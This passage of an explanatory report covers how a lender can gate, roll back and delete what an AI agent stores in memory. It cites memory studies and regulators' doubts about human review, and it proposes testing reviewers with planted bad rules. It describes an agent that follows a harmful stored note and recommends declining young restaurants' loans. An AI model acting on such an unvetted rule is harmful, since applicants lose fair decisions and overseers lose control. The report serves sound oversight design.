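| Principal-scoped retrieval | Retrieval returns an entry only to people or agents currently allowed to use it | Agents at other branches don't receive the note by default |
| Rollbackability | The firm can restore an earlier memory without undoing later deletions | Staff can go back to the memory as it was before the note |
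| Verified forgetting | After a deletion, tests recover the content no more often than a stated limit | The note doesn't survive in a summary or a search index |

These are requirements, not a finished product. A bank could meet all five and its agent could still follow the restaurant note. If the bank's policy lets the agent store lending rules, the note passes the permission check. The policy therefore has to distinguish between types of entry, and someone still has to judge whether a rule is any good.

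Lin and colleagues write the rollback requirement as:

L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀))

L is the memory the agent can use, M_t is its state now, and M_t₀ is its state at the earlier time t₀. P_t applies today's deletions and access limits to the old copy. If a customer had her data erased in July and the bank restores its June memory in August, her data must stay erased.

Restoring an old copy also throws away every good lesson learned since. The bank may prefer to remove only the restaurant note and whatever the agent built on it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, version and reason behind each claim, so that when a premise changes, software can find everything that depends on it. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent had learned new skills from its earlier ones. Removing only the harmful originals recovered little of the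 lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

How an agent writes its lessons affects how many of them are lost when source records are deleted. In another test that Lin and colleagues describe, deleting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73% of the derived memories if the agent had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% if it had summarised four turns at a time. A bank can therefore have its agent write each lesson from a small, named group of cases, though a lesson based on fewer cases has weaker support.

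Removing the note doesn't help the people it has already affected. To find them, the bank can search its retrieval log for applications where the agent retrieved the note and recommended declining. Suppose staff discover the note after three months, during which about 72 young restaurants applied. The agent retrieved the note for 58 of them and recommended declining 52. About 49 of those 52 would probably have received a different recommendation without the note. The bank needs to reopen only those 52 of the 1,800 files from that period.

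An underwriter who hasn't seen the agent's recommendation should decide these cases again, with up-to-date figures from the owners. This won't undo all the harm, because an owner may have closed the business or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. In hiring, someone else may already have the job. A gate is therefore more useful for decisions that a firm can't easily reverse.

### What a tight gate costs

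While a useful lesson waits for approval, the agent works without it. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memory can help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its method raised the success rate on a set of website tasks from 64.2% to 72.9%, and on software repairs from 81.5% to 88.5%. One lesson concerned a website for programmers, where a link called "Invite team members" led only to instructions. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts without the lesson and succeeded in all eight with it. When a lender's agent keeps making that kind of mistake, both the lender and its applicants lose time.

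But an agent that stores more doesn't necessarily learn more. Song and colleagues tested several memory methods on the same long series of software tasks. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which add lessons without weeding them out, helped at first but later did worse than an agent with no memory. After 400 tasks, Agent Workflow Memory held 270 entries and ReasoningBank held 665, while a third method, Hippo, held 83. Hippo succeeded on 82% of a fixed set of new tasks, 22 percentage points more than the better of the other two.

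Hippo is selective about which lessons it stores. It runs the agent on each task eight times and looks for a lesson only if at least one attempt failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons. A model compares the attempts and writes a lesson that includes the conditions under which it applies. The model then checks the lesson against similar entries in memory, discards duplicates and replaces conflicting guidance.

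Hippo's updates also suit change control because they delete an old entry and add a new one, leaving all other entries as they were. When Song and colleagues let the model repeatedly edit and merge entries, success on the website tasks fell to 54.6%, well below the result with no memory. A reviewer can also check separate additions and deletions much more easily than a rewritten file.

A lender couldn't copy the whole method, because it seldom learns which recommendation was right. Song and colleagues also point out that extra attempts help even without learning. An agent with no memory succeeded on 64.3% of attempts at the website tasks, but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. They cite another study in which replacing an agent's stored lessons with meaningless symbols didn't consistently make it less successful, so some of the learning that firms fear losing may have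 very little value.

A firm can check this with its own agent by copying the waiting entries into a test system and replaying recent cases where staff have established the right answer, such as which documents an applicant needed to supply. If the waiting entries prevent many mistakes, the gate is too slow, and the firm needs to add reviewers or narrow what they review.

### Approval without reading

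In 2026, financial regulators questioned how much human review can achieve. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a person to check every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put more weight on keeping overall accountability. Firms had raised similar doubts at roundtables in late 2025, where several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails (Bank of England, 2026).

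The Financial Stability Board went into more detail in a June consultation report. It said that reviewers need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and that firms should investigate staff who approve everything an agent recommends. It also said that the staff who design an AI system shouldn't monitor it after launch. The Board accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but says that firms and individuals remain accountable. It published the final report in October, according to a Bank of Japan notice.

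These doubts are mostly about checking each action or output, so they apply less strongly to a memory gate. In the lender's case, a person would review 30 possible rules a day instead of 2,000 decisions. A rule is also short, and the reviewer can see how many people it would affect. Reviewing rules is therefore a much better use of an expert's time than agreeing with one recommendation after another.

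Still, a reviewer with other work to do could approve all 30 entries in 15 minutes, and the approval log would look the same as if she had spent five hours on them. Careful reviewers also disagree. When two people independently labelled the 133 programming lessons for Qi and colleagues, they gave the same answer only 58.6% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a lesson or investigate it further, so neither reviewer would have let the lesson straight into memory. A bank that lets its reviewers choose only "approve" or "reject" would lose the option to investigate further.

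The bank can test its reviewers by adding known bad rules to the queue and removing them before they reach the live memory. Suppose it adds 20 over a month and the reviewer approves eight. If ten of the 27 real rules she reviews each day are bad, she is probably approving about four of them, which is more than the three the filter misses. Those four could also do more harm, because approved rules are exempt from the 20-day expiry. Approved rules therefore need a review date too, and someone other than the original approver should review them.
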